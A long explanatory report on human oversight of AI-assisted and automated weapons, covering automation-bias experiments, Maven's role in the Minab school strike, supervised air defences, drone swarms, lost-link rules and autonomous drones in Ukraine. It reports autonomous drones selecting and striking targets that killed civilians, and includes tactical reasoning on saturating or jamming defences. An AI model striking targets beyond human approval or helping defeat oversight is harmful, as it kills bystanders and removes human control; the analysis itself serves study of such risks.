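In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Apart from the practice scores, the table covers only AI advice in the easier rounds.

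| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same error, estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging an approval step because it shows how often a wrong recommendation led to a wrong answer. The 3.9 percent figure understates this risk because its total includes trials in which the AI was right and the cadets had no wrong recommendation to follow.

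Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That may be a result of how they counted. The number of public trials, 1,592, is close to the 1,560 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. If so, someone who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

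The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. The difference between the cadets and the public remained after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in combat, which may have helped. But the academy also selects its students, and the public took the survey three years before the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

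Participants in both experiments could reject the machine's advice more easily than operators of many weapons can, because they looked at the aircraft and gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. A Patriot operator saw the computer's symbol for the Tornado and had no image to judge for herself. The experiments tested errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

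Operators may become less likely to catch a machine's remaining mistakes as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

People can also err in the opposite direction, and Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry supports a weaker claim, that Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft but could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

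### When software proposes the targets

An air-defence operator approves one shot at a time. Software can also prepare long lists of people or buildings for commanders to approve, sometimes days before an attack. This software falls outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon, but it affects which targets people consider and how long they spend on each.

The Israeli military has used two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. Early press reports, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender generated lists of suspected fighters whom operators approved as targets within seconds. The military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Based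 on a later *Washington Post* article, they think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before an attack.

The disagreement affects what a military would have to fix. If operators approve names after a few seconds, they need more time. But careful operators can follow every instruction and still approve many wrong targets if commanders accept a low level of certainty. Suppose a commander accepts as a target anyone the software rates 90 percent likely to be a fighter. Even if the ratings are accurate, a list of 1,000 people with that rating would include about 100 who are not fighters. Operators could remove them only with information the software had not used.

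The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources and uses AI to help staff find targets and plan attacks. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped the Pentagon identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign that began in February 2026. A smaller staff can work faster, but it leaves fewer people to notice when something is wrong.

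### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Pentagon's investigation, relying on unnamed officials involved in it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives the same account and credits it to Bloomberg, so it is not independent confirmation. The Pentagon had not released its report when the Los Angeles Times article came out on 21 September.

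The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The military still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

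Early reports were less clear about the mistake. In an article published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the building was an approved target, identified as a factory. Another did not know whether the military had confused it with an arms depot nearby. By 12 March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) was citing reports of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data.

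Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because software may work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform.

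This is a limited role for AI. The site's military classification was years old, and the officials did not claim that AI had created it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports do not show that the school was among them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. Former officials cited by Military Times blamed people and the outdated data those people had put into Maven.

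Many people were involved between the database entry and the missile launch. Under US doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all take part in preparing a strike. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing an error, all five would miss it about 3 percent of the time. But if they all relied on the same outdated entry, they could all miss the error every time.

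The military had procedures that might have broken this dependence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against satellite imagery before an attack, but they apparently did not do so adequately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Their review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether they would have questioned the target.

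United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The officials who spoke about the Pentagon's inquiry said the order to hit more than 1,000 targets within a day had left less time to check each one.

### How to make refusal a real option

#### Independent information

Operators most need information that does not depend on the machine's own evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question an algorithm's output and verify it independently. A wider air picture might have saved the Tornado, and a recent satellite image would have shown a playground at Minab.

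More data on the same screen may not help. A system that merges 150 sources into one picture can make it hard to see that a label depends on a single old entry. Designers could show where each label came from. They could also ask the operator for her own judgment before showing her the machine's, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their experiment. There is usually time for this when a planner is choosing buildings, but rarely when an operator is facing an incoming missile.

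#### Displayed uncertainty

The West Point experiment gives some support for telling users how far they can trust a system. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or machine, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference among young members of the public. But the cadets were given only a general description of the adviser, and a weapon would have to show how reliable each label is. The software's confidence score is a poor substitute because it can be high in unfamiliar cases, where the operator needs a warning.

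Some kinds of uncertainty are easier to display. At Minab, the date when someone last confirmed the building's use would have been more informative than a percentage. According to an unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence and flag reasons to reject a target. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already, but they may also give staff more reason to assume that a target without a flag is safe to attack, which would lead to errors of omission.

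#### Realistic training

Scharre notes that Patriot operators now train on scenarios like the one in which the Tornado was shot down. This is sensible, because operators who never meet a false alarm in training have little chance to learn what one looks like. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces are unusually well placed to improve how people use AI, because they control their users' training and procedures.

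She also warns against assuming that more human intervention is always safer. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft better at that moment and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Training therefore has to teach operators when to leave the machine alone as well as when to overrule it. But training would not have supplied the codes or the better radio that the Tornado's attackers lacked.

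#### Limits on tempo

A commander can cap the number of attacks that staff may approve in a day, or require a fresh check of every target whose data are older than a set limit. If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take the ten people who once worked on civilian harm at Central Command 50 hours each. The one person who remained would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

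The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, so spreading the attacks over several weeks would have been a real military disadvantage. Checking the list earlier would have avoided that disadvantage. The school had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years, and staff could have corrected the entry at any time before the war. A limit on tempo is much harder to justify in missile defence, because although waiting saves a friendly jet that has been mistaken for a missile, the battery may be destroyed if the missile is real.

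#### Planted test errors

Airport security services test their staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, then telling screeners if they missed one. A military could do the same with target lists by adding a few proposals it knows are wrong, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks. It would then learn how often staff catch errors, which it cannot learn from the number of real attacks. The test might also keep staff alert when the software is so accurate that they seldom see a real error.

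A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14 percent of errors of that kind, at 95 percent confidence. She may also miss real errors that are subtler than those the testers invented. The software would have to prevent a planted target from reaching a weapon, even if everyone approved it. In live air defence, an operator who mistook a real missile for a test could let it destroy the battery, so planted errors should be used only in exercises there.

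## When a person supervises and can stop the weapon

An operator facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve every shot. For such attacks, many defences have a mode in which they fire without waiting for approval while a person supervises. The supervisor can stop the weapon, but only if she notices a problem while it is still firing.

### Why some defences fire without approval

Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun, is an American warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, so continuous fire would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an official Navy article, explains that such weapons exist to respond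 faster than people can.

The destroyer USS Gravely needed that speed on 30 January 2024. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that the ship used Phalanx to shoot down an anti-ship missile at very close range. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which would cover a nautical mile in six seconds. Earlier missiles had got no closer than eight miles, according to a CNN report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At that rate, they would have been about 40 seconds away. An official declined to tell Navy Times why the Gravely had not used a longer-range weapon.

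Nobody can consider and approve a shot in the last six seconds, so the crew must decide in advance whether the gun may fire by itself. ChinaTalk describes an operator switching on the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that Phalanx in automatic mode can engage missiles without immediate human supervision and reportedly track six targets at once. The operator of C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx, approves each engagement, so the same gun can work under either form of control.

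Aegis defends a much larger area with missiles, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) says its radar can track more than 100 targets. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that Aegis could in theory run fully autonomously, and that crews choose how far to trust it. He described their role as "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless someone vetoes its choice, because there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop".

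The Patriot got its automatic mode less deliberately. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the control logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A military fighting a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of error. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

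That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for step-by-step human control. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shoot-downs. Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent. In 1992, 11 years before Patriots shot down the Tornado and the Hornet, he urged caution but "got nowhere".

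### Before, during and after an attack

A supervisor exercises much of her control before the first shot. She chooses the mode, the kinds of target the weapon may attack and the area it may fire into. Aegis crews also use planning software to divide the radar's effort between ballistic missiles and aircraft, according to the threats they expect. The United Nations study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) distinguishes between control over a weapon's settings, control over where it operates and control over the weapon while it is in use. Settings and boundaries still limit the harm when nobody can react in time to intervene.

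During the attack, the supervisor compares new targets on her screen with what she knows about friendly flights. She may be able to cancel one target or halt all firing. A Patriot operator can also abort a missile in flight, but a Phalanx operator can't stop bullets that have already been fired.

After the weapon fires, the supervisor checks what it hit and reports any fault so that other crews can change their settings. She also has to decide when to turn the automatic mode off. If she leaves it on too long, the weapon may fire on a friendly aircraft returning to base.

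An article in War on the Rocks argues that people probably cannot meaningfully oversee a machine that does things they cannot, but that they can exercise judgment earlier, when they develop, test and field it. Relying on earlier judgment works well for Phalanx if the crew knows that no friendly aircraft are nearby and expects only missiles, but less well when circumstances can change after the crew has chosen the settings.

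### A time budget

Because of the Earth's curve, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying five metres above the water from at most about 27 kilometres away. If the radar detects the missile at that distance, it will reach the ship in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The operator cannot use all of that time. Suppose the ship must hit the missile while it is still 3 kilometres away, an interceptor takes five seconds to get there, and the radar and computer need another five seconds to identify the object.

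| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it reaches the ship | 90 s | 30 s |
| Time until it is 3 km away | 80 s | 27 s |
| Less interceptor flight (5 s) | 75 s | 22 s |
| Less identification (5 s) | 70 s | 17 s |
| Full approvals at 10 s each | 7 | 1 |

Tripling the missile's speed reduces the number of approvals from seven to one, because the interceptor and the computer take as long as before.

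If eight of the slower missiles appear together, the operator will run out of time before she can approve a shot at the eighth. With the faster missiles, she will run out of time before the second. She could keep up with missiles that arrived ten seconds apart until the ship ran out of interceptors, so an attacker gains by making them arrive together.

Interceptors also miss. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, firing one at each of the seven slower missiles will destroy all seven only 21 percent of the time, and the operator will have no time to approve more. Launching two interceptors for each approval would raise the figure to 75 percent but use up the ship's supply twice as fast.

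A crew could save time by approving fire on all eight incoming missiles as a group, which would take ten seconds in total. The weapon could still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition, since the operator would have chosen a specific group. But a friendly jet flying near the missiles may end up in that group and be fired on.

Earlier detection gives the crew more time. According to Defense Industry Daily, a ship's crew has 45 seconds from when a missile flying at three times the speed of sound appears on radar to when it hits. That implies detection at about 45 kilometres and, after the same deductions, leaves time for three approvals.

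*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) considers supervision appropriate when people may decide too slowly and do not need to approve every action. Supervision gives the crew no extra time, but the weapon no longer waits for their approval. Designers could make the computer delay each shot so that the supervisor can veto it. A 20-second delay would leave 50 seconds against the slower missile, though less time for a second shot if the first misses. Against the faster missile, the same delay would use up all 17 seconds available, and the ship would fire too late.

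### The time it takes to stop a failing weapon

In the earlier example, the supervisor took 45 seconds to stop the imaginary air-defence battery, which fired three wrong shots. Suppose she needed 20 seconds to notice that something was wrong, 15 to understand what it was, 5 to decide to intervene and 5 to act. A long delay at any one of these steps could let the battery fire all eight of its missiles.

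#### Noticing

People are bad at watching for rare events. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Reliable automation produces this kind of display. If a defensive system fails once in every 1,000 hours, a supervisor who works eight-hour watches will see a failure about once in 125 watches.

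After the Patriot shoot-downs, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time. Hawley quotes his description of their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

An alarm can draw a supervisor's attention to a fault, but people stop heeding alarms that are often wrong. Hobbs and Li cite a study of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, in which one pilot thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off. Designers therefore have to accept some missed faults to keep false alarms rare. Shorter watches would help with boredom, but they require a large enough crew.

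#### Understanding

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 shows how much longer it can take to understand a problem than to notice it. According to Scharre, the airspeed sensors froze in bad weather over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. Within 11 seconds they recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread its behaviour, made a series of errors and stalled it. They discovered their mistake too late, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and automation that was hard to follow.

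Bainbridge had described this kind of problem 26 years earlier. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be the hardest parts. The operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that a system that rarely needs human intervention may require the most investment in training. A military that buys automation to save on skilled crews could easily spend less on training them.

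A supervisor also needs to know which mode the weapon is in. In the second Patriot shoot-down, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered launchers brought to "ready", and a warning on his screen that "ready" now meant "fire" might have prevented the mistake. On some American ships, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, one mode of the self-defence system displays recommended engagements to the crew, while the automatic mode fires the weapons.

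More information on the screen does not always help a supervisor understand faster. Calabrese said newer versions of Aegis can show probabilities or the reasons for a choice. These would help a supervisor with a minute to spare, but one with 17 seconds may not finish reading them. Puscas warns that displays meant to explain AI add complexity and can weaken human control.

Software that learns from data makes the supervisor's task even harder because, as ARI notes, its behaviour is hard to predict in situations its training did not cover. If the software keeps learning after the military fields it, an operator's knowledge of how it behaves may go out of date.

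#### Deciding

A supervisor has good reason to hesitate before stopping a defence during an attack, because if she halts all firing over one doubtful target, a real missile may hit the ship. She can decide more quickly if she can cancel that target and leave the rest of the defence running. Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode was that it was mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

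The supervisor also needs the authority to stop the weapon. If only her superior may order a cease-fire, the time he takes to hear and believe her adds to the delay. On the USS Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed between a call to stop shooting and the order to cease fire.

Fear of punishment can also slow the supervisor down. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second Patriot shoot-down because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army trained them. Supervisors who expect blame both for stopping a good shot and for allowing a bad one may delay while waiting for certainty they won't get.

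#### Acting

A Phalanx can fire 75 to 150 rounds in the second or two it takes a person to press a button. When a weapon fires this fast, the person supervising it can prevent the next burst but not the first.

A second machine could intervene sooner. Hobbs and Li describe "run time assurance", in which a simple program that engineers fully understand monitors a more complicated controller and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. The controller can also be a person, as on F-16 fighters, where a system called Auto GCAS monitors the pilot's flying and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots.

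A similar monitor could stop a gun after a set number of rounds or prevent it from firing towards a friendly airfield, much as C-RAM's software blocks fire near friendly aircraft. The monitor would help only with dangers its designers had foreseen, so the supervisor would still have to watch for others.

### One supervisor and many drones

A weapon's makers can save crew by having one person supervise several drones. Researchers call the largest number she can handle the "fan-out". One common estimate is

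fan-out = 1 + (time a drone can run without attention ÷ time each intervention takes)

If a drone can run for nine and a half minutes and then needs half a minute of attention, the fan-out is 20.

At that number the supervisor is always busy, and she can keep up only if the drones need her one after another at perfectly regular intervals. In practice, two or three will need her at once. Under the simplest queueing model, in which problems arrive at random and vary in length, a problem waits about 30 seconds for her attention when she has ten drones and four and a half minutes when she has 18. The delay grows ninefold although her workload has not quite doubled, and a drone that is attacking the wrong target may continue until she gets to it.

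A flaw that all the drones share is worse. If 20 drones fail together and she corrects them one at a time, she will not reach the last one for nine and a half minutes. A command that stops the whole group would end the danger much sooner, but also the mission. To use it in time, she would need to recognise quickly that all the drones share the fault.

Field exercises run by the Pentagon agency DARPA went better than these figures might suggest. In them, one commander directed a swarm of air and ground robots at military training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but he still completed the missions. A commander can manage a large swarm by giving orders to groups and leaving the individual robots to carry them out.

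A commander can complete a mission and still miss a wrong attack, because someone following the progress of a whole group may not see what one robot is aiming at. A test of supervision would introduce a few targeting faults without warning and count the wrong attacks that happened before the commander intervened.

### The 2010 stock-market crash

Supervisors have even less chance of keeping up when automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. Scharre recounts the official finding that a program made a very large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to each other, and prices fell sharply.

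The cause is still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator held him partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Independent research points to several causes acting together. Either way, the trading programs at least made the fall worse, and people who could in principle have halted trading did not understand events in time to prevent it.

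Scharre sees a similar danger between opposing forces, because nobody can test how their systems will interact if neither side will show the other its software. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can control. Suppose a patrol drone turns to avoid a ship, the ship's computer classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and a shore battery fires back. If each response takes ten seconds, all of this will happen before a supervisor who needs 45 seconds can intervene.

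A "flash war" would probably develop more slowly than a market crash caused by trading programs, because missiles and drones take seconds or minutes to reach their targets, while trades can follow each other within milliseconds. But the damage from a flash war would be harder to undo.

Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times. Hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can stop both sides, but each can limit its own weapons, for example by having a missile battery stop after two launches until a person restarts it. An enemy who learns of the rule could send two decoys first to trigger the stop.

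### The limits that have made supervision tolerable

Armed forces have used supervised weapons for decades under fairly narrow conditions. Scharre notes that these weapons defend ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard, and attack objects, not individual people. Crews control the weapons through cables and can reach them to disable them by hand if the software fails. They can also keep the automatic mode off until an attack begins. The table shows how far these limits apply to newer weapons.

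| Limit | Phalanx on a warship | Bullfrog counter-drone gun | Swarm of attack drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Objects as targets | Yes, though some aircraft carry people | Yes, if it fires only at drones | Depends on the mission |
| Wired controls | Yes | Depends on where it is mounted | No |
| Physical access | Yes | Only with a crew nearby | No, once launched |
| Short activation | Yes, if the crew waits for an attack | Difficult under constant threat of drones | Limited mainly by flight time |

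Even under these limits, the record is only partly reassuring. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that decades of automation have gradually reduced meaningful human control. If so, an old system's long service may reflect what militaries have become used to rather than how well people supervise it. Limiting targets to objects also protects people less than it seems to, because objects can have crews inside, as the Tornado and the Hornet did.

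The Bullfrog keeps the most important limits if the US Marines use it only against drones. JURIST reports that it aims automatically but does not report who gives the order to fire. There would be considerable pressure to let it fire by itself. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second appears 900 metres away and the gun has to hit it before it comes within 300 metres. The operator has 20 seconds, enough for two approvals, so if five drones arrived together, she could not approve fire on all of them in time.

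A mistaken attack on a small friendly drone would usually kill nobody, which makes automatic fire easier to accept than it was for the Patriot. But automatic fire could also kill people in a low-flying helicopter, or people on the ground if bullets miss. A warship's stray rounds mostly fall into the sea, while those from a gun guarding a camp may land in a town. Preventing the gun from firing in certain directions would help with both dangers. Long activation is harder to avoid because small drones can appear at any hour, and a crew that leaves the automatic mode on for days will also get bored.

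Automatic fire has little justification when the targets are people on foot. An attacker running at five metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is enough time for an operator to give ten approvals. Scharre likewise argues that operators of anti-personnel weapons would lose very little time by approving each attack.

Attack swarms fall outside most of the old limits. They can search a wide area, and one supervisor may be responsible for dozens of drones at once. Because no one can physically disconnect a drone in flight, the supervisor must stop them by radio, which enemies can jam or break into. Defensive swarms that intercept other drones over a base would be easier to justify, particularly if they turned back at a fixed boundary.

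In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group proposed that states confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and make sure the weapons can be deactivated in time. For a swarm, the perimeter may be more dependable than deactivation, because a boundary stored on each drone can work without a supervisor or a radio signal. It would not protect civilians inside the boundary, who would still depend on the drones recognising them or on a supervisor who noticed the mistake and could still contact the drones.

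## When the link to the operator is lost

Approval and supervision both require two-way communication. The weapon sends the operator a picture or a label, and the operator sends back permission to fire or an order to stop. On a warship these messages travel through cables, but an uncrewed aircraft, boat or submarine usually relies on a wireless link, which an enemy, a hill or the sea can cut at any moment.

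When the link fails, a drone that needs approval to attack holds its fire, while a supervised drone keeps attacking because no order to stop can reach it, unless its designers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact. Sometimes the link fails in only one direction. An operator who still has video but cannot send commands may watch a wrong attack and be unable to prevent it. If she loses only the video, she can still stop the drone but cannot tell whether she should.

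According to Scharre, operators have effective control of a weapon if they can predict how it will behave where they use it and correct it when it behaves differently. Once the link is lost they cannot correct it, so their control depends on how well they predicted its behaviour before launch.

### How links fail

A jammer drowns the operator's signal in noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer two kilometres from a drone reaches it 100 times as strongly as an equally powerful transmitter 20 kilometres away. Better antennas and coding reduce the operator's disadvantage but do not remove it, and it grows as the drone approaches the enemy.

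Distance can break the link even when nobody is jamming it. Hills and the Earth's curve block direct radio links, so a long flight needs a satellite or a chain of relays. If five radios in a chain each work 95 percent of the time, and fail independently, the chain works about 77 percent of the time.

Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance, so submerged vehicles mostly communicate by sound. Sound carries little data and travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. If a vehicle is 15 kilometres away, its report takes ten seconds to reach the operator and her answer takes another ten to return. She can still approve an attack on an anchored ship, but the delay is too long for her to supervise a fast engagement.

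### Three rules for a vehicle without contact

Scharre describes three rules that a military could give an uncrewed vehicle for when it loses contact with its operator. Under *fail-safe*, it attacks only targets that people approved beforehand and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. Under *fail-dangerous*, it may also use limited, proportional lethal force in self-defence. Under *fail-deadly*, it may attack targets that nobody has approved.

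Imagine a drone with four missiles patrolling an enemy coast in wartime. Before take-off, a commander approves one target, a radar on a headland. An hour later, jamming cuts the link. The drone then comes across the radar, a boat that opens fire on it, and an unapproved missile launcher that seems about to fire.

| | Fail-safe | Fail-dangerous | Fail-deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved radar** | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
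| **Boat firing at the drone** | Evades or jams | Returns fire | Returns fire |
| **Unlisted launcher** | Flies past | Flies past | Attacks |

The legal risk under fail-safe is that the approval is out of date. An ambulance may have stopped beside the radar since the commander last saw a picture of it. Scharre compares the rule to the way cruise missiles and torpedoes work, and they carry the same risk. The operational risk is that the boat shoots the drone down and the launcher destroys an airfield the drone could have saved. The enemy also gains more from jamming, because jamming limits the drone to the targets on its list.

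The fail-dangerous drone is more likely to survive an attack by the boat. But its software has to recognise an attack, find its source and judge how much force is proportionate. It could mistake a coastguard's flare for gunfire, or sink a fishing boat next to the one that fired. Since nobody is aboard the drone, it would endanger bystanders to protect equipment. An operational risk is that an adversary could provoke it into shooting, which would be most dangerous in a crisis before war had begun. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may still be justified, and considers non-lethal measures the most suitable for unattended vehicles that someone might tamper with.

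A fail-deadly drone may save the airfield, but it may also mistake a crane truck for a launcher and kill the civilians working around it. It could also attack a friendly launcher that moved forward after the link broke. The enemy can choose when the drone becomes fully autonomous by jamming the link. An enemy who knows which objects fool the software can cut off the one person who might notice the mistake, then display a decoy.

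Scharre accepts that fail-deadly may sometimes be less risky for a military's own forces. But he doubts that most operations require weapons to attack new targets while out of contact, because a commander can approve fixed targets before launch and capable militaries can maintain some communication in contested areas.

How much the fail-safe and fail-deadly rules differ depends on how narrowly the commander defines a target. If he approves "any launcher on this coast" before take-off, a drone that is officially fail-safe will attack much as a fail-deadly one would. Such a drone would be autonomous under the US definition, because a type of launcher is not a specific group of targets.

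### Automatic guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones, and the usual remedy is to let software finish an attack that a person has begun. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He describes a function called "target lock", in which the operator finds and marks a target on the video and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. If jamming cuts the video or the command channel, the drone continues towards the marked target.

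Some links break because of the way the drone flies. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, drawing on the same interview, describes the lock as covering the last seconds of flight. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) likewise reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand and neural networks steered only the final part.

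A drone that works this way counts as semi-autonomous under the US definition, but once the link breaks, its operator can no longer act as a fail-safe. If a child walks up to the target vehicle five seconds before impact, the drone will still hit the vehicle. An artillery shell can't be stopped after firing either, so a reliable lock adds little legal risk of its own.

The greater danger is that the software locks onto something else. If smoke or a tree hides the marked vehicle, the software has to find it again. A Ukrainian expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes this "automatic target reacquisition" as a way to continue after jamming. If a tank and a tractor are both on the road when the smoke clears, the software is in effect choosing between them.

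A hit rate for locked-on drones would reveal this danger only if someone compared what each drone hit with what the operator had marked. It would also need to count drones that crashed on the way. Ukraine says that Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack with drones hidden in trucks, struck 41 Russian aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also says that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. The count of 41 covers the whole operation, so it cannot show how well the automatic guidance worked.

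Official and commercial descriptions often leave it unclear whether a person or the drone chose the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says the guidance system of a drone called LITAVR "identifies the target" and steers towards it, which could mean that it recognises an object the operator has marked or that it chooses one itself. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee, a drone used by a Ukrainian brigade, can work under jamming with or without a pilot, but even without a pilot, a person may still have selected the target.

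### Drones that choose for themselves

The best-documented case in this war of a drone selecting its own target is a Russian strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had warned that AI-guided versions of the Molniya, a mass-produced Russian attack drone, might evade conventional drone detectors.

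Most of what is known comes from one New York Times investigation, which other outlets have summarised. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was to choose the exact target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. According to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but they are available through resale markets.

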